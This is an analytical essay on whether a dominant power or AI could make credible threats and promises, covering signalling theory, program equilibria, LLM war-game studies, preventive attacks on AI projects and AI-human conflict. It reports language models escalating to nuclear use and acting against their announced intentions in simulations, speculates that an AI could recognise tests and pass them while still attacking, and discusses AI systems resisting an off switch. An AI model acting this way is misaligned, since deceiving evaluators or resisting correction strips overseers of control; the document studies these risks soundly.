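In Patell and Guest's model, the United States is either restrained, with no wish to trample anyone, or aggressive, and willing to do so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival can start a war before the United States gains its advantage, and that each side would lose 20 in that war. If the rival waits and the United States leaves it alone, both get zero. If the United States tramples it, the rival loses 100 and an aggressive United States gains 60. The rival therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent.

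A United States that intends to show restraint and one that doesn't would both want to seem restrained, so words alone can't prove which one it is. Governments usually deal with this problem by sending a costly signal, an action that a state with different intentions would not be willing to take. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
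|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would embarrass it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained United States from an aggressive one. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 80, because it would avoid losing 20 now and gain 60 later. An aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

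Signals of determination work better than signals of restraint because a determined state has more to gain from being believed. A government that cares little about a disputed island won't mobilise an army over it. When states signal restraint, one that is lying has more to gain from being believed than one that is sincere.

Patell and Guest attribute the difference to a decisive advantage, which lets a state make credible threats while losing almost nothing. In an ordinary crisis, a state that misrepresents its intentions may end up in a war it could lose. That danger discourages some states from pretending, so rivals can learn from what each one does. A state with a decisive advantage risks very little by fighting later, so an aggressive one can behave well until the advantage arrives and then attack. There is no separating equilibrium, meaning a stable situation in which the two kinds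 of state act differently and so reveal themselves. Rivals believed the dominant power's threats in the two-move game because it would lose so little by punishing, and for the same reason they now can't infer its intentions from its good behaviour.

Tying hands can work without revealing a state's intentions, because it changes what the state will want to do later. If an aggressive United States would gain 60 by breaking its pledge, a penalty above 60 is enough to make it keep the pledge, but with a penalty of 40 it breaks the pledge and is still 20 ahead. The usual penalties are unlikely to be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if they benefit from the breach. Foreign governments punish one another through later dealings, which a dominant power may no longer need. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the country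 would have to rule as a tyrant instead of prospering in peace, but that it would probably be too small.

In one special case, a pledge does separate the two kinds of state. Suppose the penalty for breaking it is 90, and an aggressive United States also expects to lose 25 if it leaves its rivals free to catch up. After pledging, it would lose a net 30 by trampling them or 25 by holding back. It would rather fight now and lose 20, so it refuses to pledge. The refusal shows the rival that the United States is aggressive, but it also leads to war.

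Reducible costs depend less on anyone's opinion. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips as a deposit in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals, but the deposit has to be worth more than the gains from trampling. A country made rich by AI might hardly miss a deposit that looks enormous today, so they suggest that historical artefacts might hold their value better. An aggressive state could also try to take its deposit back by force, although it would have to strike the host and its victim at the same time.

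Even a perfect signal of present intentions may not prevent an attack. In the example, a rival that is certain today's leaders are restrained will still attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that they or their successors will turn aggressive. If the chance is 2 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes 20 per cent in the twelfth year. An AI ruler with fixed goals could avoid this problem, but only if rivals could check its goals and be sure that nobody would change them.

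Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival puts a 60 per cent chance on each of three things, that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would then get one, and that it would use it to trample others. The overall risk is 22 per cent, so the rival attacks. If a modest signal lowers the last estimate to 50 per cent, the overall risk falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits. Such a signal could prevent a war before the United States becomes dominant, but it helps much less afterwards, because once the United States clearly has the advantage, the same rival sees a 50 per cent risk.

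### Taking the option away

A state could go further and make itself unable to trample anyone, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. This would make its promise not to do so believable, just as Chiang Kai-shek made a threat believable by putting his troops where they could not withdraw.

The United States could build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or systems that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. An AI that did only harmless-looking research might still help build a successor with no restrictions, or produce an invention that the armed forces could use without the AI. In theory, each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same restrictions. But that would mean creating AI systems whose goals nobody could correct, and many researchers consider the ability to correct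 them an important protection against accidents.

Restrictions could also apply to weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to be confident that the shields worked as described and that the United States had few other weapons. The sensors would also have to be impossible to fool, because the United States would have a reason to fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and its enemies would have a reason to disguise a real one. A missile that shuts down when it crosses a certain border is simpler and harder to fool, because it only has to measure its own location.

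A third proposal is a mechanism that damages its owner, for example by cutting the power to American military data centres if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran, under which a complaint brought sanctions back automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, a false alarm would disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

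These proposals suit a country that mainly wants to defend itself. A dominant power also wants to punish rivals that arm in secret, and an active shield that waited for an attack would respond too late. A shield that also responded to secret weapons programmes would have to distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory. The guarantee would then be only as reliable as the monitoring, and a rival that obeyed could still be punished by mistake.

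Patell and Guest also suggest less drastic steps, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes. How such a law defined a conflict would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might not meet that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

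### Programs that read each other

Governments have to signal their intentions because others can't observe them directly. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed what could change if players could read each other's decision procedures. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get 1.

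In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The program combines a threat with an assurance, and the other player's program can check both before it chooses.

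But this program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other's code makes it defect. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues analysed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If the claim were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. Each program can verify this reasoning, so by the theorem the claim is provable, and both cooperate. They do so even if different people wrote them in different ways, and a program that always defects can't exploit them. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs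 that have limited time to search for a proof.

Caspar Oesterheld found a simpler method in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what the other does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain stops after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.03 against Oesterheld's program, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

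A dominant AI could use a similar program to punish rivals that arm and leave the rest alone. A rival that could read the program would know that *p* was close to one and *q* close to zero without waiting decades for a record of restraint.

However, readable programs can support unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can support any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. If a weak state could secure almost nothing against a dominant AI, these outcomes include ones in which the AI takes nearly everything.

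In June 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, published a broader model of such bargaining, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. In the model, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, divide a resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a program, or to part of one, and can choose whether to find out what the other has committed to. Under one possible program, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

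Two copies of Alice's program would split the resource equally, because neither could prove that the other would accept less than half. Her program would take everything from one that visibly gives in. A weak state that proved it would always comply might therefore invite further demands. Sechser thinks a target fears such demands when it gives in to a strong challenger.

If Alice commits to demanding at least 50 per cent and Bob at least 70, they can't both get what they want, and each falls back on its plan for failure, which may be war. Timing also matters, because Alice may refuse to look at Bob's commitments for a while so that he gains nothing by making a large demand first, and Bob can do the same. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the two will reach an equilibrium, so better proof could still lead to the kind of conflict that Britain and France stumbled into in the Ohio Valley.

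His model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It helps explain what AI systems might do with provable promises, but it can't show that they could make such promises.

### Knowing which program is in charge

In Tennenholtz's game, an unseen referee runs exactly the programs the players submitted. States have no such referee, so a dominant AI could publish a peaceful program and let every rival study it while a different program controlled its weapons.

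Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't trample it, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. To confirm the second, it might have to rule out secret data centres by tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole United States. Inspectors who learned enough to be sure might also learn how to build powerful AI systems themselves, which gives the United States a reason to keep them out.

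A rival that had inspected the right system would also need to know that nobody had changed it since. Developers commonly train AI systems to refuse certain requests, but anyone with access to a system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply undo this training.

Those weights are also much harder to read than the short programs in Tennenholtz's game. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced AI model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Better tools may change this, but a dominant AI might be far more capable than any tool its rivals could build to examine it.

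A dominant AI can make its threats believable more easily than its promises. For a threat, it has to show that at least one of its systems can and will punish defiance, and a single demonstration might be enough. For a promise of safety, it has to show that none of its systems will attack a rival that complies, now or later. Being more intelligent doesn't remove this difference. Provable commitments could therefore make an AI's threats almost completely credible while leaving its promises little more credible than a government's. A dominant AI could narrow the gap by opening all its computers to inspection, but a weak rival couldn't force it to.

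### Threats that machines carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that handing a nuclear launch decision to a computer could make a threat more believable, because the risk of retaliation won't stop a computer unless someone programs it to consider that risk.

The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found no working link to the country's leaders, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch, so a person still made the final decision. Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it can't have made Soviet threats much more believable abroad.

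Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military steps to help. Some read a vague warning, some an explicit nuclear threat under human control, and others read that an automated system would carry out the threat.

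Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones and made participants more willing to back down. The additional effect of automation was less clear. All three samples gave some evidence that it made threats more credible or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

Automation also affected the assurance. Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely when a machine was in control, although the politicians did not. An accidental strike can hit a country that has complied, so a higher risk of accidents raises *q*. Suppose a rival needs a gap of 20 percentage points between *p* and *q* to comply. If automation raised *p* from 40 to 60 per cent but *q* from 10 to 45, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 15, and the rival would defy a threat that it believed more than before. The experiments showed no effect this large.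 But automated threats did make the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending than vague threats did. That reaction would be counterproductive for a power that hoped to discourage its rivals from arming.

The British participants judged a threat from another nuclear power in a hypothetical war. They had no reason to think the machine was more intelligent than they were, so the experiments provide limited evidence about a superhuman AI.

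### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play the opposing leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

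Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever chose one, even when losing badly.

One game illustrates the type-shift problem. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. In this game, which was due to end on turn 20, it held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack next, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19, and one of the game's random accidents turned it into all-out nuclear war. A long record of restraint was therefore poor evidence of what the model would do once waiting meant certain defeat.

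Payne also concludes that credible threats can speed up escalation when both sides believe them. The evidence is weak because it comes from the games in which each model played itself.

| Model on both sides | Credibility of each side | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

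Credibility was high in both Claude's game and GPT-5.2's game, but Claude's was short and violent, while in GPT-5.2's neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The two Geminis, which trusted each other least, reached the nuclear level soonest.

The rules explain some of the aggression. On each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a side that gained enough territory won. Conceding therefore lost territory immediately, and the rules didn't reward peace. Payne also assigned the models roles. One state was the aggressor, one leader was afraid of looking weak, and the other leader was unpredictable and willing to take large risks. Every game began with a crisis already under way, so the results exclude threats that prevent a crisis from starting.

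The most important limit for the question of dominance is that the two states were roughly equal. Each could destroy the other, so a model that refused to back down had reason to think it might win. The results can't show how an AI would respond to a threat from a power it had no hope of beating. Twenty-one games are also too few for firm conclusions, and developers have since released newer models.

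*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports on 320 games run with four models. In each round, the players chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking alone, and peace was better than a war in which both attacked. With two players and no known final round, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When the players could exchange non-binding messages, the figure fell to 42.5 per cent.

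The timing suggests that most of the improvement came from the AI players knowing they would be able to talk, rather than from believing one another's promises. Nearly all the wars began in the first round, and players could not read messages until the second.

Small changes in wording also affect how often models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the instructions emphasised coercion, while emphasising norms greatly reduced escalation.

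The largest of these tests found that models often answer the same question differently when asked again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. On escalation questions, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

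These were single multiple-choice questions, so they don't test how a model would behave over a long crisis. But inconsistency of this kind would make an AI's threats and promises less believable. A rival that had a copy of the AI could try to measure its reliability. The rival would need about 3,000 tests without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the AI would break its promise less than once in 1,000 decisions. An AI that recognised the tests could pass all of them and still attack.

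*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a position closer to that of a dominant power, using a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the winning move. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, so a rival relying on such an AI's restraint would need to know which language it would reason in.

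## Whether power stops shifting once one side dominates

A rival that doubts an AI's restraint has the most reason to attack while it still has some chance of winning. In Powell's theory, a patient state prefers war once it expects to lose more than a certain amount of power. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits at stake, that threshold is 25 percentage points. The threshold applies to a weaker state that expects a leader to get further ahead, as well as to a dominant power facing a rising rival, as in the earlier examples.

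Suppose AI will soon make the leader certain to win any war. A rival with an even chance of winning today is about to see that chance fall by 50 percentage points, so it fights now. A rival with only a 20 per cent chance can lose at most 20 points. Even an unbeatable leader would get only 80 out of 100 by fighting, so it would rather leave the rival anything up to 20. The rival can expect only 16 from fighting today, so the two sides can still make a deal.

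By this reasoning, the commitment problem is worst while one side is pulling ahead and eases once its rival has little left to lose. It ends permanently only if the balance of power then stops shifting.

### Sabotage before anyone dominates

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival dominate the others with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Other states would disable the rival's project first, perhaps by secretly corrupting its software and, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. They concluded that no government would risk an open bid for dominance, since each could foresee this response.

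The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments state which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

A state that makes this threat has to act before the rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too weak to act. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". Companies train better models all the time, and spies could rarely be sure which one justified a war. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also block the attack, so the threat may lead a rival to hurry instead of stopping.

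Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that such attacks are likely. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework for judging the danger. Its four variables, which Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), are the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

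As a rough illustration, suppose a state sees a 50 per cent chance that a rival's project will produce a decisive lead, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival would then crush it, which it counts as a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 20. An attack with a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project would reduce that by 12, so if attacking would itself bring a loss of 15, the state waits. If it becomes 70 per cent sure that the project will succeed, an attack would reduce its expected loss by 16.8, and it goes ahead. The rival could prevent this by spreading out its data centres. If that cut the attack's chance of success to 40 per cent, attacking would reduce the expected loss by only 11.2.

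*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack* also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. One reason may be that a state with AGI already has better weapons and less retaliation to fear. Attacks to preserve a monopoly are more worrying for the question of dominance, because the attacker is the dominant power and its victim may not have defied anyone.

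The risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to Clark, the report rates it highest when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting rewards for reaching it first. Government advisers therefore face a dilemma, because a leader who takes AGI seriously may also be more willing to bomb a rival's data centre. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more tempted to attack or discourage them from taking a great risk against an unclear danger.

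China's beliefs matter most here because the United States is the most likely leader. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American progress closely, partly because American projects are too poorly secured to keep China out. It also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt makes an early attack less likely, but it might also lead China to recognise the danger late, with little time left to respond peacefully.

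### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon thinks both hopes and fears about AGI are exaggerated. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon on the first attempt, without being able to test the plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by private coin tosses, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

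A perfect missile defence wouldn't solve the problem either, because a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities the way criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI would detect all of these too.

If he is right, a nuclear-armed state has little reason to start a war over a rival's AGI, because it could still resist invasion and extortion. But then the rival would not dominate it either. An AI lead large enough to make dominance nearly self-enforcing is also large enough to frighten nuclear powers before the rival achieves it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that these powers may strike even if the danger is imaginary, because they act on what they believe about the technology.

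Mueller has since proposed a way to make such mistakes less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter rivals' new weapons, whoever wins the race. This fits the calculation above, in which dispersed data centres removed the reason to attack. But it conflicts with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme, which works only while each side's data centres remain vulnerable. If a state began to fortify its data centres, its rivals would be losing their last chance to stop it, and they might attack before it finished.

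### Why a shared danger may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the risk of a badly designed superintelligence does not slow countries down once a race is under way, even though such an AI could ruin every country, including the one that built it. Preemption here means deploying an AI before a rival does, not attacking the rival.

In Tan's model, two states are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost and, in the simplest version, takes the whole prize if the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, both suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 8, the chance of success is 80 per cent and the catastrophe would cost each side 100. The first to deploy can expect

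0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12.

A state that lets its rival deploy first can expect −20, because it runs the same risk with no chance of winning the prize. Each state therefore prefers to deploy, although both would do better if neither did. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the first mover could expect −192 and its rival −200. The first mover would still be 8 better off, because both states face the same risk of catastrophe.

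Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first stays safe, so waiting is worth zero instead of −20. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were worth more than 35, or more than 260 with the larger catastrophe. Increasing the danger therefore makes a nuclear attack less attractive but leaves the AI race unchanged.

The result depends on each state being sure that the other will deploy. If a state thinks the chance of its rival deploying is *x*, waiting has an expected value of −20*x*, so deploying, with an expected value of −12, is better only if *x* is above 60 per cent. With the larger catastrophe, *x* has to be above 96 per cent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal to a state that thinks its rival might hold back.

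Tan acknowledges that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint could last if the danger outweighed the first mover's gain. Tan explains that they studied the decision to start racing, while Tan's model starts with the race already under way. Katzke (2025) is also more hopeful than Tan and calls the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do so. Katzke adds that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to raise the risk of a great-power war.

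Tan's claim that nuclear-style deterrence fails follows largely from the model's assumptions. In the model, the slower state can neither sabotage the project beforehand nor retaliate afterwards. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it could sabotage the project, and Fearon thinks it could retaliate. The model is a good account of what happens if the slower state can do neither.

Some of its other results are still useful. If each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the race gets worse. A state that put its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, just to keep the rival from going first. Reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind, but near the finish it would also show the losing state that time had run out, and that state might rush out an unsafe system.

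Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the slower state 42 per cent of the prize would delay deployment until the expected benefits to both states outweighed the risks. But the winner would have to honour that guarantee after becoming dominant, when nobody could force it to.

A slower race isn't necessarily safer. Sarah Kreps argues that a race is most dangerous when nobody knows how far a rival has got, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. In Fearon's terms, a quick, open race would reduce the private information that can lead states to fight, but power would shift faster, which worsens the commitment problem.

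### Bargaining with a machine that keeps improving

The side that pulls ahead might be the AI itself. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's reasoning to a conflict between people and AI systems with different goals and roughly equal power. Goldstein thinks Fearon's two reasons for war make it more likely in this case than between human states.

The first is private information. Suppose people think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, the AI systems put their own chance at 50 per cent, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Out of 100, people then expect to get 72 by fighting and the AI systems expect 40. These add up to 112, so no deal can give both sides what they expect from war. The arithmetic is the same as for a shift in power. War follows if the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent, which is 25 points above the total if both sides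 agreed on the odds.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons that kill people may not affect software. AI systems may also analyse the same evidence in unfamiliar ways, and many people may assume that machines will always be docile and so put the human chance of winning at 100 per cent.

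The second is the commitment problem. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they increasingly help to build their successors, so people can't rely on a bargain with today's systems. Some of the bargains people would most like to make also shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes easier to coerce later, and people who let an AI improve itself become easier to defeat. Smaller concessions reduce the shift but don't eliminate it.

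Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. A cap would address the commitment problem directly, but the AI systems would need some assurance that people wouldn't use it to gain an advantage over them.

He limits the argument to AI systems of roughly human power. If they were vastly stronger, he thinks bargaining models would be as uninformative as they are about a person stepping on an anthill. The examples above support this limit, because in them an unbeatable leader leaves its rival a share only to avoid a fight that would destroy something the leader wants. The leader leaves at most 20 per cent if war would destroy a fifth, and at most 2 per cent if war would destroy 2 per cent.

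Less destructive wars can therefore bring the danger back even when a rival is already weak, so power settles only when war also stops becoming less destructive. The rival with a 20 per cent chance of winning was willing to make a deal because it could keep up to 20. If it expects the leader's weapons to become so precise that war will soon destroy only 2 per cent, it fights, because it can expect 16 by fighting now and no more than 2 a year by waiting.

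### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That monopoly might have made the United States dominant.

The United States made its main demand in June 1946, when its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no government able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under the American plan it would have had to abandon its own programme and admit inspectors while the United States was still armed, trusting the stronger side's assurance that it would disarm later. The United States didn't threaten war if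 the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

Some people wanted to go further. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country it did not fully trust before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

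President Harry Truman's government never adopted such a policy. Many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong and would lack public support. They also had good reason to doubt it would succeed. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in July 1946 and fifty in July 1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe, since the United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

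The Soviet Union defied the United States even while only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Britain, but he supplied the city by air rather than fight his way in. Stalin lifted the blockade the following May.

American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. Groves thought it might need up to twenty years, and he had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore to slow it down. But Soviet geologists found enough uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, and spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first one. An American aircraft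 picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test less than a week after it happened.

The case supports RAND's doubts about preventive war. The state could see a large shift in power coming and had a unique weapon to stop it, but chose not to. But war would have been so destructive and uncertain that Powell's limit would have been high, and officials expected several more years of monopoly, so they had little reason to fight at once. A superhuman AI that could win almost without loss would lack the first reason for restraint, and good intelligence might remove the second.

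### What would keep the balance still

Once a power dominates, it will stay at peace only if its rivals can't recover. The less a war would destroy, the less a rival has to grow before the dominant power has a reason to attack, and a patient ruler would count slow gains too. So unless the balance of power barely shifts, an AI that wins easily will keep finding reasons to attack even rivals that have obeyed it.

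A dominant side could try to stop power from shifting by controlling what rivals need. Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium because nearly all of them come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, and those factories rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022.

Better software weakens this kind of control. If it takes 100,000 chips to build a dangerous AI today and the number falls by two thirds each year, about 400 will be enough after five years. The dominant power would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips, including old ones that it let rivals keep. Rivals could also build their own chip factories, as the Soviet Union found its own uranium. Denying rivals the inputs might stop power from shifting, but doing so would probably cost more over time.

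The other way to stay dominant is to grow at least as fast as everyone else. Suppose the dominant power has 99 times its rival's resources, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If both grow at the same rate, the rival's chance stays at 1 per cent. If the leader grows by 5 per cent a year and the rival by 10, the rival's chance reaches 9 per cent after 50 years and passes 50 per cent after a century.

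Followers can often grow faster because they copy what the leader had to invent. A dominant AI might prevent this by keeping its discoveries secret, or by seizing the resources of the solar system first, as MacAskill imagines. It would then keep its lead in resources without making any threats, unless someone discovered a way for a small force to defeat a large one.

Fearon expects discoveries that would at least let a small group do great harm, and he thinks AGI would make it easier for individuals and small groups to obtain biological, chemical and perhaps nuclear weapons. Such groups couldn't overthrow a dominant power, but they could do it serious harm if it punished them, and they wouldn't need an economy visible to satellites. An AI with spare copies would have little to fear from a disease, but a human government would have to watch everyone, however far ahead of other states it was.

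### How long leads in AI last

So far, no leader in AI has kept its rivals far behind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken one another repeatedly since 2023. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall. These leads are all shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years.

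These figures are weak evidence about a power that is willing to suppress its rivals. The law forbids AI companies to destroy one another's data centres. They buy chips from the same suppliers, hire one another's staff and publish some of their research. They sell access to their models, and competitors can train their own models on the answers. A dominant power could keep its best systems secret and seize or destroy the computers of any rival that came close to matching them.

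American export controls are the closest thing to a test of suppression, and Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones despite them. But the controls had gaps, the US government changed them several times, and it never tried to stop Chinese AI development altogether.

A short lead could also matter more in the future than it does now. If AI made research ten times faster, a leader seven months ahead would make almost six years of progress at the old rate before its nearest rival reached the same speedup. Whether that was enough for lasting dominance would depend on how the leader used the time. If shutting down every rival project took a year, the nearest rival would begin its own acceleration five months before the leader finished. The leader would therefore have to move against its rivals almost at once, while they still had enough power to make fighting worthwhile.
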